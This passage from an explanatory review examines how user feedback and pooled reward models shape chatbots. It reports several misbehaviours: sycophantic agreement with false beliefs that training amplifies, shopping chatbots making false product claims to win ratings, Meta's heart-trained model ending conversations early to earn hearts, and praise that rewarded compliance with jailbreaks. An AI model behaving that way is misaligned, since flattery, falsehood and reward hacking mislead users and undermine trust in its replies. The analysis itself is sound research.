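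- **A faulty measurement.** In four cases, the annotator seemed to have misread the task, which calls for a clearer task or better screening.
- **A real but unsettled view.** One case fell into this group, which the researchers would keep for training.

Because they had selected these cases for their inconsistency, the counts do not show how common each kind is in the whole dataset.

Removing inconsistent raters can change the results. In a second dataset, of harm ratings for prompts, the more consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Filtering out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model. They also point out that consistency checks miss some misunderstandings. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean "informative"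 and another always takes it to mean "comforting", both will pass every retest.

### Finding feedback in real conversations

Developers have to find reactions before they can clean them. Liu and colleagues used two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The second comes from a website where people try out and compare chatbots. Earlier researchers had labelled selected messages from LMSYS as positive or negative. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in each of 109 conversations from the two collections.

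The researchers found feedback, including rephrased requests and requests for clarification, in 30 of the 34 second messages from WildChat, and in nearly every message from the fifth onward in both collections. When two of them labelled the same conversations, their agreement on what was feedback had a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

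The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, the same job. On the earlier set of selected messages, everything it marked as feedback was feedback (100% precision), and it found 69% of the feedback (its recall). On the fully labelled conversations, precision fell to 61% and recall to 36%. When the model also had to tell praise from complaints, only about a quarter of the messages it labelled as praise were praise. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models probably do better, but errors of this size would add a lot to the noise already in users' reactions.

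Even real praise sometimes rewarded the wrong behavior. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic, on average, than random requests, and the researchers found examples of users praising the chatbot for not refusing improper requests. In LMSYS, many requests that led to praise were jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules, and the praise encouraged it to continue. A model trained to repeat whatever earned praise would learn to comply with such requests. Complaints had less to do with refusals, which made up under 3% of replies and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere.

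### Whether complaints improve a chatbot

Because of the trouble with praise, Liu and colleagues focused on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini replace the replies that users had complained about, and fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the results. In one version, GPT-4o-mini saw only the user's first request. In the other, it also saw the original reply and the complaint. As a control, they trained on new replies to randomly chosen requests.

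They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are longer and come from real users. These are the results for training on WildChat:

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
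| Requests that led to complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests that led to complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint gave the best MT-Bench scores and the worst WildBench scores of the three kinds of training. With LMSYS data, it scored higher than random requests on MT-Bench for Vicuna but not for Mistral, and again scored lower on WildBench for both models. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows the instructions less closely.

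They also used a reward model to compare the two kinds of rewrite directly. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the rewrite that used the complaint scored higher.

| Conversations | Reward model sees the complaint | Reward model sees only the first request |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 48% | 19% |
| WildChat | 44% | 9% |

Someone might ask for a graph and then add, "Could you label the y-axis?" A reward model given only the first request has no particular basis for preferring a graph with a labelled axis. The 19% is therefore weak evidence about whether the user would have liked the rewrite. The 48% is harder to dismiss, since the reward model was given the complaint and still did not favour the reply that used it. But the two kinds of rewrite also differed in another way, because GPT-4o-mini was given the weaker chatbot's original reply whenever it was given the complaint, and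 it may have copied some of that reply's faults.

### The case for feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, respond that the feedback is useful and the problem is the scoring. In their experiments, a model revises the same flawed reply with and without seeing the feedback, so differences in the original reply can't affect the comparison.

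The first experiment required errors with a known correction, so a model planted four kinds of error in answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics. It reversed cause and effect, left out a crucial detail, swapped one name or number for another, or inverted a condition. In one example, it changed an instruction to delete a database's inactive users into one to delete all its users. The model also wrote the kind of brief correction a user might send.

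Gemini 3 Flash, the larger of the two models that revised the answers, fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. Qwen3-8B, the smaller one, improved by more than 30 percentage points with feedback. Vaguer feedback helped less. Saying only that the answer was wrong raised the larger model's success rate by about three points on average, but lowered it by five when the error was a reversed cause and effect.

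The second experiment used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. A judge model checked whether each revised reply dealt with the complaint.

| Model revising the reply | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had an LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose the better of the two revisions without seeing the feedback. On the real conversations, it usually chose the revision written without the feedback. To see whether this was a mistake, the researchers limited the comparison to cases where only the revision written with the feedback had fixed the problem. For the larger model's revisions, the judge picked the fixed reply in 54.6% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of the real ones.

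There are two possible explanations. Revisions written without feedback changed the style more often, and the judge seemed to favor the polish. Judges were also less accurate on errors they could not have corrected themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions, it picked the correct one 87.7% of the time if it could fix the same error without feedback, and 72.2% if it needed feedback.

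### How far the reply holds up

The measure used for the real-conversation results favours feedback by design. It scores whether a revision dealt with the complaint, and only one of the two revisions came from a model that had read the complaint.

The difference between addressing feedback and fixing the answer matters little when errors are planted, because the feedback names the true correction. Human checks agreed well with the judge in those cases (a kappa of 0.81). Real users can be wrong, vague or interested in something else, and on 63 real cases the kappa was only 0.24. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call the measure an approximation for real cases.

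The 34% figure has the same weakness, because the researchers used the same measure to decide which real replies counted as fixed. The judge may have been right in some of the cases where it seemed to miss the better reply. The planted errors are firmer evidence of a blind spot, since the judge failed to pick the correct revision in 45% of the cases where there was only one.

The blind spot could explain why rewrites did so badly in Liu and colleagues' comparison when the reward model wasn't given the complaint, but not why they only tied when it was. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model on their revisions, so their results don't overturn the losses on WildBench. But their planted errors do show that a correction can contain information a strong model would otherwise miss.

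### What the filter throws away

Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash decide whether each complaint would improve the reply for another user who asked the same question. Some complaints applied only to the person complaining, as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and later said that it should be vegan. They told the model to keep complaints about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems or missing crucial information, and to reject matters of taste, such as "Make it shorter", and anything specific to one user's situation.

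The filter kept 47.9% of the complaints. A human reviewer checked 165 decisions and found 86.1% correct and 7.3% incorrect, and did not know enough about the subject to judge the rest. The filter is sensible for training one chatbot for everyone, since most people who want a pasta recipe have not asked for a vegan one.

The rejected half of the complaints contains the evidence that personalisation needs, such as who is vegan, who wants short answers and who dislikes the tone. If developers delete it before training, no later method can recover those preferences from the cleaned data. Developers could instead train the shared model on the general complaints and store each personal complaint with the user who made it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that the rejected complaints might be useful for personalisation, but did not test this. Their results therefore cover only complaints that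 passed the filter, and do not show how much a chatbot gains from learning a user's tastes.

Sorting complaints is hard because the filter processes them one at a time. If 90% of users find the recipes too long, it will label each of their complaints as a matter of taste, and the shared model will never learn to write shorter recipes. The filter can also make the opposite mistake. A user in Britain might write, "The emergency number is 999, not 911." If the filter labels this as a factual correction and it is applied to everyone, it will mislead users in the United States. To find out how widely a complaint applies, developers need to count how many users make it and know something about who they are.

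Separating preference from noise takes several complaints from the same person. *UPSHIFT* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a user's corrections, on average, push replies toward what that user likes. Any single correction may be unclear or concern something else, but a steady preference should remain when software combines many of them. Suppose a user has reacted eight times to the length of replies and always wants them shorter. If software misreads 20% of such reactions, there is a 94% chance that it will read most of the eight correctly. If it misreads 40%, the chance falls to 59%.

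## Why one reward model for all users fits an average user

A single reward model trained on all users' feedback can give a higher score to the reply that is worth less to users on average, even if every user reacts, the software interprets every reaction correctly, and the data are unlimited. Training on those scores can then make the dialogue system give that reply to almost everyone.

### How a slight lead becomes a rule

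Suppose a chatbot can give a short or a long reply to a question. For 70% of users, the short reply is better by 1 unit of utility, which measures how much a reply is worth to a user. For the other 30%, who need the detail, the long reply is better by 3 units. Each user chooses between the replies according to the Bradley–Terry model, with that user's own utilities as the rewards.

| Users | Utility lead of the short reply | Chance of choosing the short reply |
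|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 73.1% |
| 30% | −3 | 4.7% |
| Average of all users | −0.2 | 52.6% |

The pooled reward model has no data on which user made each choice, so it can fit only the short reply's 52.6% win rate. It scores the short reply ln(0.526 / 0.474) = 0.10 higher than the long one, even though the long reply's average utility is 0.2 higher.

The order flips because choices understate strong preferences. A gap of 1 unit moves a user's choices 23 percentage points from an even split, and a gap of 3 units moves them 45 points. Each minority member cares three times as much, but their choices count only about twice as much, which is not enough to outweigh a majority more than twice as large.

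How much a lead of 0.10 matters depends on β, the weight of the KL penalty. If the starting policy gives each reply half the time, the best policy gives the short reply with probability σ(0.10 / β).

| β | Share of short replies after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 74% |
| 0.02 | 99% |

At a β of 0.02, nearly everyone gets the short reply, including people who would choose the long one 95% of the time. Collecting more feedback would only make the 52.6% estimate more precise.

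### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a person's judgement but is not part of the reward model's input. In the example, the hidden context is whether the user needs detail. It could also be the day of the week, a lapse of attention, or the standard a rater had in mind.

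One hypothetical example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company that runs it asks customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority benefits slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

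With more than two replies, the pooled ranking follows a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each reply by the probability that a random user prefers it to another reply chosen at random. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks replies in this order if it has unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and can give each reply any reward.

The proof starts from the point where training stops, when no change to any single reward would improve the fit to the recorded choices. Leaving aside a small term that keeps the rewards from growing too large, this happens when the following holds for every reply a:

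sum over c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over c of the actual win rate of a against c

Here c runs over the other replies. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for reply a, and the right side is its actual number of wins. A reply with a higher reward has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so its predicted total is higher. Since predicted and actual totals match, it also has more actual wins and therefore a higher Borda count.

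DPO has the same property, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. It raises the probability of the replies with the highest Borda counts by the largest factor.

The Borda count is often harmless. If people's tastes vary around the average in the same way for every reply, and independently from one reply to the next, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility. The two rankings differ when a reply matters a great deal to a few people and little to the rest, as with the Pell Grant.

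The Borda count can also favour a compromise that few people want much. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups who read summaries:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Mildly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility, but it comes first in the pooled ranking because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others.

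Another weakness is that a reply's Borda count depends on which other replies it is compared with. In a second example from the same researchers, reply B ranks above reply A when a third reply makes up 2% of the replies being compared. At 4%, A ranks above B, even though nobody's preferences have changed. To see how common this is, the researchers estimated how much political groups valued the possible answers to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing the mix of answers being compared could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top-ranked answer for 136. A chatbot's developers choose which replies to compare, so a routine decision about data collection can change which replies users get.

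Social choice theorists have long known that Borda voting also rewards exaggeration. A user who wants long replies can raise their ranking by marking short replies as worse than every alternative, even those the user likes less. One user among millions would have little effect, but an organised group might have more.

### What anonymous choices cannot reveal

In a population where every user prefers the short reply by 0.10, the short reply wins 52.6% of the time, just as it does in the 70/30 population. If each person makes one anonymous choice, the two populations produce identical data. But the long reply is better on average in the 70/30 population and the short reply is better in the other, so no method can pick the better reply in both from this data. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such data, and Shirali and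 colleagues extended the result to any preference model in which choice probabilities change smoothly with utility.

A second choice from the same person helps distinguish the two populations. If people choose afresh each time, users in the 70/30 population repeat their first choice about 70% of the time, because many of them have a firm preference. Users in the nearly indifferent population repeat theirs about 50% of the time. The developers need to know only that both choices came from one person, not who that person is.

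Shirali and colleagues use such linked choices to estimate how much tastes vary, and adjust DPO accordingly. In a simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured replies in the middle, while the adjusted version favoured the replies with the highest average utility. The adjustment is an approximation, and it worked better when the researchers made it stronger than the theoretically recommended level.

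An exact method exists, but it wastes most of the data. It requires one person of each type to judge every pair, and it trains only on pairs where they all agree. In the short and long example, the company could form panels of ten, with seven people from the majority and three from the minority. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a unanimous panel chose the short reply are:

e^(7 × 1 − 3 × 3) = e^(−2) = 0.14

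Unanimous panels choose the long reply 88% of the time, in line with average utility, but only about one panel in 10,000 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types of user, any similar method that trains directly on preferences must also discard every case where raters disagree to find the best policy. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores, which requires knowing each rater's type.

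### Detecting disagreement

Developers can at least look for signs that hidden context matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a range of possible utilities instead of a single score. A reply that some people love and others hate gets a wide range. The method also calculates r², the share of the variation in utility that the replies themselves explain. A low r² suggests that something outside the replies, such as who is judging, has a large effect.

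The researchers tested this on a public dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The version of their method that describes each range by a mean and a variance had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 on the harmlessness data alone. Its r² fell to 0.53 on the combined data, which had no labels to show which standard applied.

They also used the ranges to make a reward model more cautious. When they rated each reply by the bottom end of its range, the model scored a harmful reply above a safe one for 13.4% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. The cautious model was about two points less accurate in judging helpfulness.

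For users with different tastes, the same caution would favour replies that nobody strongly dislikes. That might protect a minority from the worst replies, but it would not give its members the replies they want. The method also needs many different replies to work out the ranges. With only the short and long replies, the only data would be the 52.6%, and the method could not distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one.

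### Distortion and the mythical user

The reversal in the short and long example costs users relatively little. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, examined how bad it can get. They describe a pooled reward model as the tastes of a "mythical" user, who best explains everyone's choices but need not resemble any real person. To measure what real users lose when a policy serves this mythical one, they borrow a ratio from voting theory:

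distortion = highest average utility any policy could reach / average utility of the trained policy

The comparison covers only policies within the same KL limit. A distortion of 1 is the best possible, and a distortion of 2 means users get half the utility they could have had.

In this analysis, utilities run from 0 to 1, and a user prefers reply A to reply B with probability σ(s × (u(A) − u(B))). The comparison temperature s determines how reliably users choose the reply they like more. With s at 3, the example of the short and long replies fits this scale if the minority values the long reply at 1, the majority values the short one at 1/3, and each group values the other reply at 0. The average utility is then 0.30 for the long reply and 0.23 for the short one, so giving everyone the short reply has a distortion of 1.29.

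Gölz and colleagues proved that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than:

(s / 2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

When s is 3, this is 1.66. The proof uses a large set of replies, one of which a small minority of users loves. The other users care slightly about all the other replies and not at all about that one. The groups are sized so that every reply wins half its comparisons. The data then look like coin flips, so no method can find the loved reply except by guessing.

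An approach called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It works directly with win rates and looks for a policy that no rival policy can beat more than half the time on average. Standard RLHF and DPO have weaker guarantees:

| Method | Worst-case distortion with no KL limit | Worst-case distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about s, at most about s²/4 | Grows at least exponentially with s |

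These are approximations for large s. If people choose their least favourite reply over their favourite 1% of the time, s is 4.60. Gölz and colleagues' exact formulas then guarantee a distortion of at most 2.34 for Nash learning and at most 5.5 for RLHF without a KL limit.

The exponential losses come from a mismatch between the replies people compared and the replies the policy can give. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve a reply C. The reward model fits those comparisons well but can put two other replies, A and B, in the wrong order because they are rarely compared with each other. If the starting policy almost never gives C, the KL limit keeps C rare, and training has to choose between A and B using that wrong order. Something similar could happen to a company that trains a new chatbot on feedback about an old one with a different style. Nobody has yet established how large the distortion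 can be when the compared replies come from the starting policy itself.

These are worst cases, and a typical population may lose much less. Nash learning also doesn't solve the example of the short and long replies. The short reply wins 52.6% of the time, so always giving it is the only policy that no other policy can beat.

### Timing the choice

Someone with a strong preference usually decides quickly, so response times can help show how strong a preference is, which the choice alone does not reveal. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold in favour of one. The evidence builds up faster when the difference in utility is larger. Without response times, the model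 reduces to Bradley–Terry.

In the 70/30 population, this model predicts that choices of the long reply take about 20% less time, on average, than choices of the short one, because many of those choices come from people with a strong preference. In the population where everyone prefers the short reply by 0.10, both choices take equally long. So response times can distinguish two populations that look identical from their choices.

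Echenique and colleagues first estimate the threshold from response times, then give quick choices more weight. They prove that, as data accumulate, the estimate approaches the true average preference even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. They also tested the method on 13,793 decisions by 98 people choosing between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. At the largest sample size, its estimate had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the average of the participants' individually estimated preferences, where 1 means the same direction. The Bradley–Terry estimate levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement was consistent but small, on a task where Bradley–Terry already did well.

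Chatbots would be a harder test of the method. It assumes that everyone has the same threshold, though some people are more careful than others. Comparing two replies also requires reading them, which takes longer when one is long. The researchers discuss adjustments for both problems, but standard preference datasets do not yet record response times. A user who presses thumbs-down after ten seconds may also have spent part of that time doing something else.

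### Objectives for groups

Even a perfect estimate of average utility would lead the company to give everyone the long reply, which 70% of users like less. Some researchers therefore want training to account for each group's utility as well as the average. Under a max-min objective, for example, the best policy is the one that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible.

Suppose the majority gets a utility of 1 from the short reply and 0 from the long one, and the minority gets 3 from the long reply and 0 from the short one. The max-min policy gives the short reply 75% of the time, so both groups average 0.75. But comparisons reveal only differences in utility. If the majority's utilities were 6 and 5 instead of 1 and 0, its members would make the same choices. The minority would then be worse off than the majority under any policy, so the max-min policy would give everyone the long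 reply.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of people's rewards avoids this problem, and they recommend equal weights. They acknowledge that a policymaker may have good reasons to give disadvantaged people more weight. A max-min objective can still make sense if developers have another measure of how well off each group is, such as the share of its members who complete their task.

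Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, compare how well each group does with how well it could do under the best single policy for that group. The developers name the groups in advance, and a user can belong to several, such as parents and people who work from home. For each group, the algorithm keeps a probability for each reply. It draws a user's reply from a weighted average of these probabilities across all their groups. After each comparison, the algorithm updates the probabilities and weights for that user's groups.

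With enough data, every group gets the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole, and one comparison per user is sufficient. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but a group that makes up 1% of users needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 10%.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. The table shows the average distortion for whichever of six groups fared worst.

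| Method | Distortion for the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Group-based algorithm | 1.08 |
| Each coffee equally often | 1.12 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 |

Compared with serving the coffees at random, Nash learning raised average utility but lowered it for several groups, including the worst-off. The researchers chose the groups partly using a reserved sample of the ratings, so the test suits groups whose tastes are known to differ. Whether someone works from home, for example, may be unrelated to how long they like their answers. When group membership is unrelated to taste, the algorithm can do no better in the worst case than a single policy for everyone.

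A small simulation suggests that separating users by taste also helps a reward model predict their choices. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, created 60 artificial raters, of whom 20 preferred concise replies, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. A single reward model predicted their choices 46.9% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. When the researchers sorted the raters into three clusters by the replies they had preferred and trained a model for each, accuracy rose to 67.9%. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

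Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the gap to a majority that outweighed the minorities, but they assigned the same number of raters to each taste. The dataset had only 971 comparisons and the reward models were very simple, so chance or the choice of model may explain part of the gap. The result still illustrates how little a pooled model can learn when people want opposite things.

### Whether to average at all

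Choosing a better way to average does much less for users in the short and long example than knowing which reply each of them wants:

| Policy | Utility for the 70% | Utility for the 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reply for everyone | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Long reply for everyone | 0 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Each user's preferred reply | 1 | 3 | 1.6 |

Gârbacea argues that language models should aim for this, because the minority gains and the majority loses nothing. As evidence, Gârbacea cites improvements of 15% to 30% for personalised models on LaMP, a collection of tasks for testing personalisation. Information about the user should help most on tasks like these, so answers to ordinary questions may improve less.

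The strongest practical reason for pooling is that it reduces noise. Suppose every user mildly prefers reply A to reply B, choosing it 60% of the time. In eight reactions from one person, there is a 17% chance that most favour B and a 23% chance of a tie. With reactions from thousands of people, developers would almost certainly identify the preference correctly. Personalisation therefore helps when people differ a lot and each person provides enough evidence, but when they differ little, a personal model mostly fits noise.

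People also agree on many judgements. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge replies to questions where cultural background might matter. Three people saw each question and marked each of its three replies as acceptable or not. For 79% of the questions, two or more replies were each accepted by at least two of the three people. Chua and colleagues point out that a reward model trained to pick a single winner would discard replies that most people accept. One type of reply was the single winner on only 14 of the 107 questions, though a majority accepted it on 73.

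They interpret this as evidence that people judged the replies from different but equally valid cultural viewpoints. The 79% figure alone cannot establish this, because participants accepted about 65% of all replies, and random acceptance at that rate would still have left around 80% of the questions with more than one majority-approved reply. The written reasons participants gave are better evidence of distinct viewpoints. The high acceptance rate can also support pooling, since one well-chosen reply will often satisfy most people, though an acceptable reply may still be far from the one a person would have liked best.

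Some standards should be the same for everyone. Shirali and colleagues give truth and safety as reasons to prefer a single policy, and Gârbacea agrees, proposing three categories:

- **Personalise freely:** tone, length, format, and how much the reply assumes the user knows.
- **Personalise with safeguards:** sensitive or value-laden topics, and conversations with vulnerable people.
- **Keep the same for everyone:** factual accuracy, safety-critical information, and protection of other people from harm.

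It is not always clear whether an answer should depend on the user. Chua and colleagues give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963, so people may reasonably give either year. A chatbot could choose the date according to the user's region, but a single reply that explains both dates would be more accurate and serve everyone.

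Safety also complicates the case for average utility. The 30% with the strong preference might want help breaking into someone else's account, and counting their preference at full strength would then make the chatbot worse. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Neither the Borda count nor average utility includes harm to people outside the conversation, so developers have to account for that harm separately.

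Critics of personalisation also worry that a system could use a detailed profile of someone to manipulate them. Gârbacea replies that averaged models influence people too, by imposing the majority's norms on everyone. That is a fair criticism of averaging, but personalisation still adds a risk, because a model without a profile cannot tailor its persuasion to one person's weaknesses in the same way. Gârbacea accepts that the risk is serious and proposes letting users see, correct and delete what the system has learned about them.

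The company has no profile of a new user, so it has to rely on what it knows about everyone. A higher β would still keep the chatbot from giving 99% of people the reply that won 52.6% of the comparisons. The chatbot would keep giving both replies, and a user's reactions to each would help show which one that user prefers.

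## What goes wrong when approval becomes the reward

A user's reaction to a reply records what they thought when they read it, which can differ from how well the reply served them. Suppose a shopper asks a shop's chatbot which 8K television to buy. The chatbot recommends a set and wrongly says it has 8K. The shopper presses thumbs-up, buys the set and discovers the error when it arrives. The shopper rated the reply honestly, but training on that rating makes the false answer more likely.

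In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on immediate ratings from customers simulated by a language model. In one training run, the simulated customers' ratings rose steadily while the value of their purchases fell. About 100 people then shopped with a chatbot trained this way. On average, they rated it 3.74 out of 5 before learning whether their purchase met their needs, and 2.65 afterwards. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the item, was 64%.

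The researchers also scored each outcome. Buying nothing scored 0, buying an unsuitable item scored −1, and buying a suitable one scored up to 1, depending on the price. The average was −0.16, so people would have done better to buy nothing.

### How training widens the gap

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Suppose a user writes, "Sydney is the capital of Australia, right?" The starting policy agrees 20% of the time and otherwise explains that the capital is Canberra. People like to hear that they are right, so they choose the agreeing reply 62% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its reward is then 0.5 higher than the correction's. The share of agreeing replies after training depends on β, the weight of the KL penalty:

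| β | Replies that agree with the user |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 97% |

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a general condition for when training increases sycophancy. Training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(reward/β), up to a constant, so sycophancy increases exactly when the average of this factor is higher for the starting policy's agreeing replies than for its correcting ones.

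The exponential gives extra weight to the highest rewards, so a few very appealing replies can determine whether training raises or lowers agreement. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while 90% of the agreeing replies have a reward of 0 and 10% have a reward of 3. Agreement has the lower average reward, 0.3. With β at 2, training reduces agreement from 20% to 17%. With β at 0.5, training raises it from 20% to 58%, because the policy concentrates on the few agreeing replies with a reward of 3. So even if a short training run makes a chatbot more honest, a stronger one may not.

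Shapira and colleagues also measured the bias in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions and added a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing replies had a higher average reward for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

They then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. With more replies to choose from, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others, because optimisation amplifies whichever tendency the reward model already has.

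Collecting feedback from people with opposite opinions does not cancel this bias, because each of them may reward agreement with their own opinion. A reward model trained on the pooled feedback can then learn to favour agreement with whoever is writing. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the message also judges the reply, since that person may believe a mistake that the reply repeats. User feedback always comes from the person who wrote the message.

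### Meta trains a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to add a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned these hearts into a reward and tested the result on real users.

The researchers chose hearts partly because they were linked to retention, defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after the first day of use. When hearts' share of a user's first-day reactions was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. The same increase for thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and for thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for how many messages people sent on the first day and how often they generated images, but it cannot show that earning a heart brings users back, because people who already like the chatbot may both give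 hearts and return.

Meta then trained a reward model to predict the probability of a heart from the reply and up to ten earlier turns of conversation. The training set had a million examples, with hearts overrepresented to make up for their rarity. The reward model was pooled, because it had no information about the user beyond the conversation. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the reply with the heart higher about 85% of the time. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also marked down some proper refusals, which users seldom reward with a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Meta left the problem to a separate safety reward.

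To check the reward model, Han and colleagues used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts when Meta tested those versions. But Meta had not trained any of the ten directly on hearts, and a score that predicts hearts very well for ordinary replies can become less reliable once a chatbot is trained to raise it.

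The final step was to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on three rewards. The helpfulness reward came from annotators' preference pairs and had a weight of 0.7. The safety reward, also based on annotators' judgements, had a weight of 0.3. The heart reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, and training moved it toward the one with the highest reward, with a KL penalty to limit how much the model changed.

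Meta then assigned users at random to one of the three versions:

| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate among users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

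Han and colleagues describe the helpfulness losses as 4% and 16%. Percentages of a Bradley–Terry score mean little, because only the differences between scores are meaningful. The loss at the higher heart weight was 0.25, which corresponds to annotators preferring the original chatbot's reply about 56% of the time.

The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. They also became more likely to end the conversation. Users often give a heart when saying goodbye, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data. The chatbot learned to say goodbye before the conversation was over, with endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" At a weight of 0.3, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user's messages were unclear. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as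 the original.

Han and colleagues saw no reward hacking at a weight of 0.1. But in one of their examples from that version, the model replies to a user's greeting by saying it was nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day.

### What 28% more hearts means for a user

Each version answered about a million prompts. The original rate of 0.1% gives about 1,000 hearts, and the 28% increase raises that to about 1,280, so more than 99.8% of replies still received no heart.

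The increase is also too small to imply much about retention. It adds 0.028 percentage points to the rate of hearts. Even if hearts caused people to return, and the odds of returning rose by 8% for every 10 points, this increase would raise those odds by only about 0.02%.

The extra hearts came disproportionately from role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. Someone who asks for help with a tax form may find the new tone irritating, but if they never gave hearts before, their irritation can't lower the heart rate. The total can rise because a few enthusiastic users give more hearts, even while many others like the chatbot less. To find out whether this happened, Meta would have to compare satisfaction user by user, including users who never press the heart.

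The smaller increase is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 18.7%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although several hearts may come from the same person.

### OpenAI withdraws an update

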